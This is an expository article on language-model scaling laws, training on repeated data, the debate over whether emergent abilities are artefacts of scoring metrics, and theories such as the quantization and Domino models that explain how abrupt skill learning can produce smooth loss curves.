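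The best recent evidence that the regularity continues far beyond Chinchilla's scale comes from Microsoft's MAI-Base-2, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, only some of which are used for each token. *Universal scaling law* (2026) uses a series of much smaller Microsoft models and the first three of MAI-Base-2's 95 checkpoints to forecast the loss over the rest of its training. The forecast covered a roughly 130-fold increase in computation and came within 0.3% of the final loss, though the test was done after the training run had finished.

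Microsoft's fit for the series is L(C) = 0.696 + 0.428 × (C/10²²)^−0.177. Each tenfold increase in computation removes about a third of the loss above the floor of 0.696. The exponent is almost the same as the 0.178 that Pearce and Song give for Chinchilla, but the floor is much lower than Chinchilla's. A floor depends on the text and how the tokenizer splits it, so comparing the two floors would not show which model is better.

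Some evidence also suggests that a pure power law is slightly wrong. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) fits formulas to Chinchilla runs with up to 4 billion parameters and tests them on larger ones. Excluding the test runs with the highest losses, the average error was 1.34% for a power law and 0.79% for a curved surface. On a loss of 1.94, an error of 1.34% is 0.026, which is nearly as much as Chinchilla's loss would fall with twice the data, so a forecast with that error can be too rough to decide between two training plans.

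Power laws can also predict losses on data other than text. In *Predict before you train* (2026), a power law predicted the losses of five particle-physics models to within 1%, even though the models used up to 113 times as much computation as the runs used to fit the law. Its constants apply only to that kind of data and training, and laws for language models have the same limitation. *Scaling with Collapse* (2025), for example, finds that the loss curves of models of different sizes line up after rescaling, provided that developers adjust the hyperparameters with size in a particular way. A developer who changes the mix of text or the optimiser may need to fit the law again.

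### When the text runs out

Hoffmann and colleagues' formula treats every training token as new. Developers increasingly have more computation than good text, so they train on the same text for several full passes, called epochs. According to *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), a 2023 study by Muennighoff and colleagues found that repeating text for up to about four epochs worked almost as well as using new text, and that useful gains continued to about 16. In their formula, further repetition becomes less and less useful but never harmful. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026), however, the loss began to rise when the researchers repeated text too often.

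Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, add a penalty for this. In its simplest form it is P × R × N/U, where U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of extra epochs and P is a fitted constant. The penalty grows with model size because larger models memorise repeated text sooner. The researchers then trained the model that each formula favoured, given 500 million different tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ operations:

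| Formula | Parameters | Epochs | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 700 million | 10 | 3.02 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 950 million | 7 | 2.96 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 2.88 |

Because Chinchilla's formula adds separate terms for parameters and data, it predicts that a shortage of text raises the loss by the same amount for small and large models. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* that the increase was greater for larger models, even after they had tuned the number of epochs and the weight decay for each model. A formula that links parameters and data fitted their results much better.

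These experiments used models of at most a few billion parameters. The loss can still be predictable when models train on repeated data. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), a law fitted to models with 14 and 30 million parameters held for models up to 20 times larger, with as many as 64 epochs. Microsoft also repeated text when training its models and matched the amount of repetition across runs of different lengths.

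### What the loss leaves out

These formulas describe only the average loss and have no terms for translation, arithmetic or any other ability. Most abilities affect a small fraction of the tokens. Suppose one four-digit sum appears in every million tokens. A model that learned to add would reduce its penalty on that sum from 9.2 to zero, which would lower its average loss by about 0.000009. An error of 0.3% in forecasting Chinchilla's loss would be about 600 times larger than that reduction. Kaplan and colleagues warned in 2020 that smooth improvements in the loss might hide apparent qualitative changes in capability.

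## Emergent abilities, and whether the metric produces the jumps

Scaling laws describe a smooth decline in the average loss. On some individual tasks, however, smaller models did no better than guessing, and then a larger one did much better. Researchers had collected dozens of examples of these jumps by 2022. In 2023, a team at Stanford argued that many of the jumps came from how researchers had scored the answers.

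### What the definition requires

Wei and colleagues define an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. In practice, they looked for tasks on which performance stays close to random up to some scale and then rises well above the random level. Random performance is 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options, and about zero if the model has to write out the answer.

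The second part of the definition is that extrapolating from smaller models would not have predicted the ability. If several smaller models all score 25%, extrapolation predicts 25% for a larger model too, however well it will actually do.

Neither part of the definition requires the ability to appear suddenly. An ability that grew slowly from nothing over a thousandfold increase in size would still be absent in small models and present in large ones. But the published graphs seemed to show abrupt changes, which Wei and colleagues called phase transitions, and the later dispute has mostly been about whether the changes are abrupt.

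### The evidence up to 2022

GPT-3's arithmetic was one of the first examples. OpenAI trained eight versions of the model, with between 125 million and 175 billion parameters, and gave each of them 2,000 random problems of each type after a few solved examples. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports a large difference between the two biggest:

| Task | 13 billion parameters | 175 billion parameters |
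|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | about half right | 100% |
| Three-digit addition | under 10% | 80.2% |
| Three-digit subtraction | under 10% | 94.2% |
| Four-digit addition | under 10% | about 25% |
| Two-digit multiplication | under 10% | 29.2% |

Memorisation explains little of this. OpenAI searched the training text for the 2,000 three-digit additions and found only 17 of them. The wrong answers often came from failing to carry a 1, a mistake we would expect if the model was computing the sums. Not every unusual task produced a jump, however. The same models' scores on unscrambling words generally rose smoothly with size.

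Many more examples came from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests introduced in *Beyond the Imitation Game* (Srivastava et al., 2022). The published version describes 204 tasks from 450 authors at 132 institutions. One arithmetic task covers three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 scored close to zero on it until it had 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA until it had about 69 billion. Scores also jumped on unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian and converting phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling.

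Two co-authors of the survey by Wei and colleagues sorted 210 BIG-bench tasks by looking at the graphs. Their lists give the following totals:

| Pattern as models grow | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| Smooth improvement | 58 |
| Jump with GPT-3 or LaMDA | 25 |
| Jump only with Google's larger PaLM models | 42 |
| No model better than random | 45 |
| Other, such as noisy results or no link with size | 40 |

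So jumps were common but far from universal. Five versions of a simple arithmetic task were classed as smooth, and arithmetic tasks in general were less likely to jump than the two authors had expected. People can also disagree when sorting graphs by eye. The survey lists a task about chemical elements as smooth, but the Stanford team later used it as an example of a published emergent ability.

On the MMLU exam questions, Gopher and Chinchilla models with 7.1 billion parameters or fewer scored about 25%, the same as guessing, while the largest model in each family scored 60% or more.

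The other test, Word in Context, asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that the cause might be its architecture or next-token prediction itself. Chinchilla also failed, but PaLM, which has the same basic design and the same kind of objective, then scored above chance at 540 billion parameters, so neither the design nor the objective made the task impossible.

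### How few models each graph contained

A graph can't show how steeply an ability rises between two model sizes if nobody trained a model in between. The table shows how many sizes Wei and colleagues list for each model and how far apart the two largest are.

| Model family | Sizes | Two largest (parameters) | Increase in training computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 8 | 13 and 175 billion | 14 times |
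| LaMDA | 13 | 69 and 137 billion | 5 times |
| Gopher | 4 | 7.1 and 280 billion | 43 times |
| Chinchilla | 4 | 7.1 and 70 billion | 66 times |
| PaLM | 3 | 62 and 540 billion | 9 times |

The graph of Chinchilla's MMLU scores has no points between 7 billion and 70 billion parameters, so the score could have jumped at 40 billion or climbed steadily across that range. LaMDA provides better evidence because it came in 13 sizes, but its jump in arithmetic still falls between two models whose training compute differs by a factor of five. Each point is also a single model, so the graphs don't show how much scores vary between random seeds.

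The threshold also isn't fixed for a given task. Wei and colleagues report that PaLM with 62 billion parameters did better than chance on 14 BIG-bench tasks where GPT-3 with 175 billion and LaMDA with 137 billion had not, despite using less computation than either. They suggest better training data and differences in architecture as possible reasons. Measured in parameters, the threshold for arithmetic has since fallen much further. In *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters solved every problem in a set of simple additions and subtractions, and OLMo 2 with 7 billion solved at least 99%, both without instruction tuning. Both trained on far more text than GPT-3, so they aren't smaller by every measure.

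### How smooth progress could look like a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, proposed an explanation that requires no sudden change in the models. It has five premises:

1. As models grow, their average loss on each token of the answer falls smoothly.
2. The probability of getting a token right is e^(−loss), so it rises smoothly too.
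3. The marker gives credit only if every token is right. If errors are independent, an answer of L tokens is right with probability p^L, where p is the probability for one token.
4. The test has a limited number of questions, so a low success rate can look like zero.
5. Researchers test few large models, so a gradual rise can look like a single step.

If a model gets each token right with independent probability p, it gets a whole five-token answer right with probability p⁵, which is 3% if p is 0.5, 17% if p is 0.7, 59% if p is 0.9 and 95% if p is 0.99. A model that gets half the tokens right therefore seems almost unable to do the task, even though it may already have learned much of what the task requires.

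The next table applies this to an invented family of models whose loss halves with every tenfold increase in parameters.

| Parameters | Loss per token | One token right | All five right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1.6 | 20% | 0.03% | 4.0 |
| 100 million | 0.8 | 45% | 2% | 2.8 |
| 1 billion | 0.4 | 67% | 14% | 1.6 |
| 10 billion | 0.2 | 82% | 37% | 0.9 |
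| 100 billion | 0.1 | 90% | 61% | 0.5 |

The smallest model would almost certainly score zero on a test with 100 questions, but it would get about three right on a test with 10,000. Someone who tested only the models with 100 million and 100 billion parameters would see the score jump from 2% to 61%.

Still, the score takes three tenfold increases in model size to make that climb. Longer answers wouldn't make the climb steeper on a graph where each step along the size axis is a tenfold increase. Getting the same score on a 20-token answer requires a quarter of the loss, which takes a model 100 times as large. This moves the whole curve to the right without changing its shape. In this formula, the steepness depends on how fast the loss falls as the model grows.

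GPT-3's score on three-digit addition rose from under 10% to 80.2% as the number of parameters grew 13.5-fold. Under the formula, that rise would require the loss on those answers to fall more than tenfold. Over the same range, the parameter term in Chinchilla's scaling law shrinks only by a factor of about 2.4. Either GPT-3's loss on sums fell much faster than its average loss, or something else made the score rise more steeply. One candidate is the way the model produces answers. If it always outputs the most probable digit, a small change in probabilities can turn a wrong digit into a right one.

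The assumption of independent errors with a constant p is also false, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. GPT-3's 80.2% on three-digit addition corresponds to p = 0.95 if the answers have four digits, and the same p would give 76% on five-digit answers. The model got about 25% on four-digit addition, so its accuracy per digit was lower on the longer sums. The argument still holds because it needs only a rough version of the formula, but we can't use the formula to predict GPT-3's score on long sums from its score on short ones.

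Multiple-choice questions need a different explanation, since the answer may be a single token. The usual score gives a full point if the right option has the highest probability and nothing otherwise. If a model's probability for the right option rises from 0.30 to 0.32 while its probability for the strongest wrong option falls from 0.32 to 0.30, its score on that question goes from 0 to 1. But a test averages thousands of questions. If their scores go from 0 to 1 at different model sizes, the average rises smoothly, so this scoring produces a jump only when many questions' scores change at about the same size.

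### The three tests of the explanation

The first test used the GPT-3 family, including versions that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. Schaeffer and colleagues gave the models two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition problems, then scored the same outputs in two ways. Accuracy, which required the whole answer to be right, jumped. Token edit distance, the number of tokens to add, delete or replace to correct the answer, improved smoothly.

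They also generated more test questions. With these, even the smallest model scored above chance on accuracy, so the ability had seemed completely absent partly because there were too few questions to detect it. This is the strongest result in the paper, because it contradicts the claim that the smaller models couldn't do these sums at all.

The smooth curves are less convincing because only four model sizes were available, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The largest model is 26 times the size of the next largest, so the curves can't rule out a sharp change between the two.

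Edit distance may also improve when a model learns something other than addition. When two four-digit numbers have a four-digit sum, a model that guesses every digit gets an average of 3.6 wrong. With the partial rules described earlier, a model that can work out the last digit gets 2.7 wrong, and one that can also work out the first, apart from a possible carry, gets 2.3 wrong. Learning to carry then reduces the number to zero. The early progress is real, but a steady fall in wrong digits doesn't mean that the ability to carry is growing steadily.

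For the second test, the team analysed published BIG-bench results. Their emergence score divides the overall change in performance by a typical change between neighbouring model sizes. Performance scores of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 45 give an emergence score of 43, while a steady climb from 5 to 45 in steps of 10 gives 4. Of the 39 metrics that BIG-bench tasks used as their main measure, at most five showed possible emergence. The team also used a list of emergent abilities that Jason Wei had compiled by hand. More than 92% of the BIG-bench cases on it were measured with either the multiple-choice score described above or exact string match, which requires the whole answer to be right.

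That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks used each metric. If nine tasks in ten used one of these two, about nine jumps in ten would fall under them even if the metric made no difference. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that BIG-bench often scored the same task with several metrics, and that the others showed no emergence. They also found that when they took tasks on which LaMDA's multiple-choice score had jumped and rescored them with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the truth, the jumps disappeared.

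They add that anyone who searches enough graphs will find some jumps by chance. With at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about 10 model families, there are roughly 88,000 combinations to graph.

The third test produced jumps on purpose in networks that process images, where nobody had reported emergent abilities:

- Small networks learned to compress and reconstruct photographs. Their average error fell smoothly with size, but the share of images with an error below a chosen cutoff rose abruptly.
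- Transformers learned to classify handwritten characters. Accuracy on single characters rose gradually, but it rose sharply if the network had to get several in a row right.
- Versions of LeNet, the small image classifier, showed the same pattern with handwritten digits when the score required a whole set of them to be right.

These experiments show that a metric can make gradual progress look like a jump, but they can't establish that this happened with GPT-3 or PaLM.

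Schaeffer and colleagues won an Outstanding Paper award at NeurIPS in 2023, and their argument became widely known in a stronger form than the paper supports. Schaeffer told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that the "mirage" existed only because of how programmers chose to measure performance. The paper claims only that some reported emergent abilities appear to be mirages, and it explicitly leaves open whether language models can have emergent abilities.

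### What Wei and colleagues had already tried

The metric explanation wasn't entirely new. Srivastava and colleagues had reported that tasks with sudden breakthroughs often involved several steps or "brittle metrics". Wei and colleagues had tested the idea and thought it was incomplete at best. When they scored three BIG-bench tasks with metrics that give partial credit, including BLEU, the jumps remained.

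This reply was weaker than it looked, because partial credit doesn't guarantee a smooth score. BLEU compares sequences of up to four words, so a perfect three-word answer can score zero because it contains no four-word sequence. In simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues, BLEU and a related metric, ROUGE-L-Sum, fell sharply when the error rate per token rose slightly, for instance from 5% to 10%.

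Wei and colleagues also measured the loss on the correct answers to six tasks on which LaMDA's scores had jumped. In all six, the loss improved even among the smaller models, whose scores were still close to random, as the metric explanation predicts. But for the three tasks with written answers, the loss also bent visibly where the score jumped. For the multiple-choice tasks, the loss may not have measured the right thing.

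Suppose a model must choose between Canberra and Sydney as the capital of Australia. If it learns only that the answer should be an Australian city, it might raise the probability of both from 0.001 to 0.05. The loss on "Canberra" would fall from 6.9 to 3.0, but the model would be no better at choosing. In the three multiple-choice tasks, the probabilities of right and wrong answers moved together among the smaller models and separated only at the size where accuracy rose.

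### When only a complete answer is any use

Another reply is that strict marking often matches what people need. A phone number with one wrong digit reaches the wrong person, and a program with one wrong symbol may not run. Suppose a job takes 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes the job 37% of the time. At 99.9%, it finishes 90% of the time. A gain of less than one percentage point per step more than doubles how often the model finishes the job, and someone who relies on it would notice.

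Using a smooth metric is also a choice. If the right answer is 9795, then 9796 and 1795 are the same edit distance from it, although one is off by 1 and the other by 8,000. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best metric depends on what people value, and say they know of no study of whether human judgements have thresholds of this kind.

A jump under strict marking can therefore reflect a real change in how useful a model is, even if nothing jumped inside the network. Whether the jump was also surprising depends on what people could have predicted. Wei and colleagues could see from their loss curves that LaMDA had been improving, but they couldn't predict from those curves the model size at which its scores would rise sharply.

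Even a good forecast of p may not be good enough. Suppose a developer predicts that a future model will get 90% of tokens right, with a margin of five percentage points either way. For a five-token answer, the forecast score is 59%, but it could be anywhere from 44% to 77%. For 20 tokens, the range is 4% to 36%. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists thought the Stanford work had not fully dispelled the idea of emergence. (Forecasters have since tried better methods, with mixed success.)

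### Tasks that stay at chance until the loss falls far enough

The most direct experimental challenge came from Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They compared models by pretraining loss instead of size. To make the losses comparable, they trained more than 30 models with the same tokenizer, basic architecture and mix of English and Chinese text. The three main models had 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and were trained on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens. They tested a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens.

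Models of different sizes had almost the same scores when they had the same loss. On eight of the twelve tests, including reading comprehension and general-knowledge questions, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four, all three models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. Those four were MMLU, a Chinese exam collection called C-Eval, the school math problems in GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K.

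Du and colleagues then replaced accuracy on MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures. The probability that the model gave to the right option showed the same turning point. The Brier score, where lower is better, started to fall before that point, but they argue that this early fall didn't reflect any knowledge of the answers.

Two models that ignore the question illustrate their argument. The first always gives option A a probability of 1. Its Brier score is 0 on the quarter of questions where A is right and 2 on the rest, which averages 1.5. The second gives each of the four options a probability of 0.25 and always scores 0.75. Changing from the first method to the second halves the Brier score, even though both are guessing. Only a score below 0.75 shows that a model can tell right answers from wrong ones, and the tested models scored that low only when their loss had fallen to about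 2.2.

This may also undermine the Stanford team's result with LaMDA. Du and colleagues suspect that the published Brier scores were divided by the number of options. If so, only the largest LaMDA model did better than guessing on the four tasks, and the smaller models improved smoothly only in how they guessed. This reading fits Wei and colleagues' observation that larger LaMDA models gave less extreme probabilities.

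Du and colleagues therefore define an ability as emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. With the same amount of training text, larger models have a lower loss, so a threshold in the loss produces a threshold in size. The definition also helps explain why the threshold in size can move. Meta's LLaMA, for example, beat GPT-3 on MMLU with only 13 billion parameters, after training on more and better text.

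However, scores on the four tests stayed flat and then climbed gradually. This pattern fits the description "absent in smaller models, present in larger ones", but it doesn't show an ability appearing suddenly.

The evidence also has gaps. The team used continuous measures only on the two exam collections, so strict marking could still explain the flat part of the curve for the mathematics problems, which require an exact final answer. None of the 28 smaller models got clearly above chance on the four tests, which leaves three training runs to show what happens below the threshold. The figure of 2.2 applies only to this text and tokenizer. Nobody knows why four different tests should share a threshold. Du and colleagues suggest that these tests are harder than the other eight, but they didn't test that explanation.

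*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) looks for abrupt changes without using a task score. It tracks continuous measures of a small model's output during training, such as word length and vocabulary, and finds that several change abruptly at the same time. This is evidence that strict marking doesn't produce every jump, but it concerns changes during training, not differences between model sizes.

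### Which claims the objection defeats

When people say that an ability emerged, they may mean that the score jumped, that the underlying competence jumped, or that nobody could have predicted it. The metric objection affects each claim differently.

The objection explains why scores jumped, but it does give good reason to distrust how steep the jumps looked, because small tests turn low scores into zeros and large gaps between models hide whatever happened in between.

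Given this objection, a jump in exact-match accuracy is no longer good evidence that the model's underlying competence jumped. Gradual progress on a more generous metric isn't good evidence that competence grew gradually either, since a model may score better on it by learning partial rules or guessing better. The case for gradual progress is strongest for GPT-3's arithmetic, where even the small models got some sums right, though their loss on sums may still have fallen unusually fast. Du and colleagues' results on MMLU and C-Eval favour a real threshold followed by gradual improvement. For most of the 67 BIG-bench tasks with reported jumps, the published scores aren't enough to tell whether competence jumped.

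It is also unclear which ability these tests measure. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* discusses a study by Lu and colleagues, who concluded that supposedly emergent abilities come from in-context learning combined with memory and knowledge of language. GPT-3 did depend heavily on examples in the prompt. It solved 4.0% of four-digit additions with no examples, 14.0% with one and 25.5% with several. But if larger models do better because they use examples better, we still need to know whether that ability grows gradually or suddenly.

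Schaeffer and colleagues only partly refute the claim that emergent abilities are unpredictable. Wei and colleagues were wrong to infer that an ability is unpredictable because small models all score close to zero, since a larger test or a different metric may reveal a trend. But Schaeffer and colleagues predicted how existing models' scores would change under different marking, whereas a developer needs to predict the score of a model that nobody has trained yet. OpenAI's advance forecast of GPT-4's programming results is better evidence that such predictions are possible, at least for problems that smaller models can sometimes solve.

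## How a smooth average loss can hide abrupt learning

As the example of four-digit sums showed, learning a rare skill barely changes the average loss. Suppose a skill matters for one token in 100,000, and a model suddenly learns it, cutting the loss on those tokens from 5 to 1. The average loss falls by only 0.00004, and noise would hide a drop that small. If the loss on single tokens varies with a standard deviation of 2.5, the average over a batch of 4 million tokens has a random error of about 0.001, roughly 30 times the size of that drop.

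If the model learns 10,000 such skills at different times, its average loss falls by 0.4 in steps too small to see. But the curve would look the same if each skill improved gradually. To tell the two apart, researchers have to measure the loss on each skill separately.

### The quantization model

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, used this idea to explain why the loss follows a power law. They propose three hypotheses:

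1. What a model has to learn consists of separate pieces, such as a fact or an algorithm, which they call quanta. At any time, the model has either learned a quantum or it hasn't.
2. Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and networks learn the most useful ones first. More scale adds further quanta from the same ordered list.
3. The share of predictions that use the quantum in position k on the list follows a power law, pₖ ∝ k^−(α+1), where α is a positive number.

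The shares must add up to 1, so each equals k^−(α+1) divided by ζ(α+1), the sum of k^−(α+1) over all k.

Assume that each prediction depends on one quantum, and that learning the quantum lowers the loss on those predictions from b to a. After the network has learned the first n quanta, its average loss is:

Lₙ = a(p₁ + … + pₙ) + b(pₙ₊₁ + pₙ₊₂ + …) = a + (b − a)(pₙ₊₁ + pₙ₊₂ + …)

Replacing the remaining sum with an integral from n to infinity gives:

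Lₙ ≈ a + (b − a)n^−α / (αζ(α+1))

The removable loss, the part above the floor a, therefore falls as n^−α. For α = 0.4, doubling n multiplies it by 2^−0.4, or about 0.76. The table shows the removable loss as a percentage of its value before the network has learned anything.

| Quanta learned | Removable loss left | Drop from the next quantum, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 31% | 1.1 |
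| 100 | 12.7% | 0.05 |
| 200 | 9.7% | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 5.1% | 0.002 |
| 10,000 | 2.0% | 0.00008 |

The model still learns every quantum in a single jump, but after the first hundred the jumps are too small to show on a graph. When Michaud and colleagues replaced the assumption that all quanta lower the loss by the same amount with others, they still got power laws or curves close to them.

Developers choose the number of parameters, N, and the amount of data, D, so the theory has to relate n to both. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to N, and the removable loss falls as N^−α. If the network needs some minimum number of examples to learn a quantum, it learns only the quanta that appear at least that often in the training data. Then n grows as D^(1/(α+1)), and the removable loss falls as D^(−α/(α+1)). For α = 0.4, the exponent is 0.4 for parameters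 and 0.29 for data. The exponent for training steps is the same as for data if the time to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to its frequency.

The data exponent should therefore be smaller than the parameter exponent. Chinchilla's published exponents, 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data, are roughly consistent with the theory, which predicts a data exponent of 0.25 when the parameter exponent is 0.34. The corrected exponents, 0.348 for parameters and 0.366 for data, don't fit because the data exponent is larger.

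### Five hundred parity problems

To test the mechanism, Michaud and colleagues built a dataset with known quanta, called multitask sparse parity. Each input is a string of 600 bits. Exactly one of the first 500 bits is 1, and its position determines which of 500 subtasks the network must do. Each subtask has its own fixed set of three positions among the other 100 bits, and the answer is whether the number of 1s in those positions is odd or even.

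The network has to find the right set of three positions out of 161,700 possibilities. As in the earlier example, where the target was the product of two inputs, no single bit correlates with the answer. Knowing two of the three bits doesn't help either.

The researchers made subtask k appear with a frequency proportional to k^−1.4, which corresponds to α = 0.4, and trained networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 500 units. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped. Because the drops came at different times, the total loss fell smoothly. Wider networks and networks trained on larger datasets learned more subtasks, roughly in order of frequency.

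The numbers matched the theory less well. The loss fell as a power of the number of training steps, with an exponent of about 0.45 compared with a predicted 0.29. One reason is that a subtask a tenth as common took about 6.5 times as long to learn, instead of the expected ten times.

The experiment shows that a smooth power law can come from many abrupt gains. But the researchers built the power law into the data, so the experiment can't show that natural text has the same structure.

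In *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) worked out how abrupt each gain should be. In their model, the network's strength at each skill is a product of two weights, so it follows the same S-shaped curve as the two-weight network described earlier. The only difference is that the speed of learning is proportional to the skill's frequency, so rarer skills take longer. After they set one constant using a network that was learning a single skill, the model predicted when a two-layer network would learn each of five skills.

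On this account, skills are learned by degrees. With the earlier starting value of 0.001 and a target of 1, a skill takes about twice as long to reach 90% of its final strength as it takes to reach 10%. That rise looks like a jump on a graph with a logarithmic time axis, but for a rare skill it can stretch over a large part of the run on a linear axis.

### The same search in real language models

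Michaud and colleagues then measured the loss of seven models from Pythia, a family of open language models from the research group EleutherAI, on each of about 10 million tokens. Excluding embedding tables, the models had between 19 million and 6.4 billion parameters. The average loss of the six smaller models followed a power law with an exponent of 0.083, but the largest model did not fit the curve.

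The loss on some individual tokens stayed high up to a certain model size and then dropped, but on most tokens it improved at several sizes. Borrowing from genetics, Michaud and colleagues call tokens monogenic if they depend on one quantum and polygenic if they depend on several. If the theory is right, most tokens in real text are polygenic, although the derivation assumed that none were. Unlike in the parity problem, the losses also didn't divide into a solved group and an unsolved group.

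Even the sharp drops may be due to chance, since each model size was trained only once. Michaud and colleagues say that several runs with different random seeds would be a better test.

"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" tried to directly identify quanta, its term for the separate skills a model learns. It took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted well and grouped them by the gradients they produced. If two tokens push the same parameters in the same direction, the model probably uses the same part of its network to predict both. Many of the groups made sense, such as one in which each token continued a sequence of numbers.

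The sizes of these groups should also follow a power law. A loss exponent of 0.083 implies that the sizes fall with an exponent of 1.083. The measured value was 1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. On the parity problem, the same method gave about 1.1 when the true value was 1.4. An error of this size would change the theory's predictions a lot. Doubling the number of quanta would leave 94% of the removable loss if α is 0.083, but 85% if it is 0.24. The group sizes are therefore compatible with the theory but aren't much evidence for it.

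### Splitting the loss by direction

If a token depends on several skills, its loss curve can be smooth for the same reason as the average. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, therefore split each token's loss further. Their method, POLCA, divides the parameters' movement between two checkpoints into perpendicular directions. For each token, it multiplies the slope of the loss along a direction by the distance moved in that direction, then adds a correction for curvature. This gives every token a separate loss curve for each direction. Clustering then groups tokens whose curves change at the same time.

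The researchers tested the method on a transformer with 9 million parameters learning to add three-digit numbers. Some output digits required carrying a 1, and the researchers checked whether any method would put those digits in a group of their own. They also counted groups with a hidden breakthrough, meaning one after step 1,000, when the average loss had already levelled off.

| What the groups were based on | Highest share of carries in any group | Groups with a hidden breakthrough |
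|---|---|---|
| Each token's ordinary loss curve | 51% | 0% |
| Loss split by single parameters | 79% | 2% |
| Loss split by direction (POLCA) | 97% | 36% |

The ordinary loss curves separated the digits by position but did not reveal carrying. POLCA did, and a group with 90% carries had already appeared in the second direction, so the result was not only due to making many groups and picking the best one.

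The 36% figure is harder to interpret because Kangaslahti and colleagues date a breakthrough to the point where a curve speeds up most. Even a gradual curve has such a point, so the figure shows that many groups changed late but doesn't measure how suddenly they changed.

Kangaslahti and colleagues also trained a 40-million-parameter model on Wikipedia. In 22 of the 26 directions they examined, at least one group of tokens had a simple grammatical description, such as "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. For some groups, the ordinary loss fell smoothly while the contribution from one direction changed abruptly. Whether that counts as abrupt learning depends on whether the direction corresponds to a real skill, and the researchers acknowledge that a direction may mix several skills. Nobody has yet applied the method to a large model, partly because it needs very frequent checkpoints.

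### Skills that wait for one another

In the quantization model, the network learns all its skills in parallel, and rare ones take longer. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of Skill Learning*, found that learning one skill can also delay another. They used Adam to train a small network on two parity problems, one ten times as common as the other. The rarer problem took only about twice as long to learn, rather than the expected ten times, and rapid progress on it began only when the network had finished learning the common one. They call this the Domino effect.

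The explanation lies in how the optimiser treats the size of a gradient. The effect is clearest in SignGD, a simplified relative of Adam that uses only the sign of each parameter's slope and moves every parameter the same distance. Suppose the common skill gives a parameter a slope of −10 and the rare skill gives it a slope of +1. The total is −9, so the parameter moves in the direction that improves the common skill. While the common skill's slopes are much larger, they determine nearly all the signs. Once the network has learned the common skill, those slopes shrink towards zero and the rare skill's slopes determine the signs instead. The steps are as large as before, so the network learns the rare skill just as quickly. With plain gradient descent, the two gradients add up without this interference, and the rare skill progresses slowly from the start. In simulations, Adam fell between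 the two.

The Domino model takes this to the limit. The network learns its skills strictly one after another, and each takes the same amount of time. For α = 0.4, the two theories compare as follows:

| | Quantization model | Domino model |
|---|---|---|
| Time to learn the 100th skill, compared with the first | 631 times | 100 times |
| Exponent for training steps | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| Exponent for parameters | 0.40 | 0.40 |

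When Liu and colleagues trained networks on multitask sparse parity with the best settings for Adam, the exponents tended to fall between the two predictions. Michaud and colleagues had measured 0.45, slightly above both predictions. The Domino model's equal exponents are closer to Chinchilla's corrected values, though Liu and colleagues don't claim that the model fully describes how language models scale.

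Both theories also fail to predict a power law in the loss if the frequency of skills falls as 1/k, because α is then zero. This pattern, known as Zipf's law, holds roughly for words. Liu and colleagues also simulated a network with more skills than parameters, so that the skills interfered with one another. With frequencies of 1/k, its exponent for parameters was about 0.34, the same as Chinchilla's. The match may be a coincidence, but it shows that quite different mechanisms can produce similar power laws, so a smooth power law is weak evidence for any one of them.

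### Abilities that need several skills at once

A model can't add long numbers reliably if it can add digits but not carry. *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (Okawa, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) studied this kind of dependence in small image generators. Each picture showed a circle or triangle that was red or blue and large or small. The training pictures covered only some of the eight combinations, and a small blue triangle differed from all of them in at least two of these three properties.

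At around the 20th pass through the data, the network learned to draw combinations that differed from the training pictures in one way. At around the 40th pass, it suddenly became able to draw small blue triangles. Until then, it had kept making the triangles red, the more common colour.

Okawa and colleagues scored each picture by multiplying the probabilities that its shape, colour and size were right. If these are 0.95, 0.10 and 0.95, the score is 0.09, although their average is 0.67. Raising the probability for colour to 0.95 lifts the score to 0.86. Part of the sudden rise therefore comes from the scoring, as with the five-token answers in the previous section.

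Okawa and colleagues also give a simple formula for the timing. If a network has a probability q of learning each skill at every step, the probability that it has learned all n skills after t steps is (1 − (1 − q)^t)ⁿ. For q = 1%, the probability after 100 steps is 63% for one skill but only 10% for a set of five. After 300 steps, it is 95% and 78%. The combined ability develops later but then nearly catches up. They warn against applying their results directly to large models.

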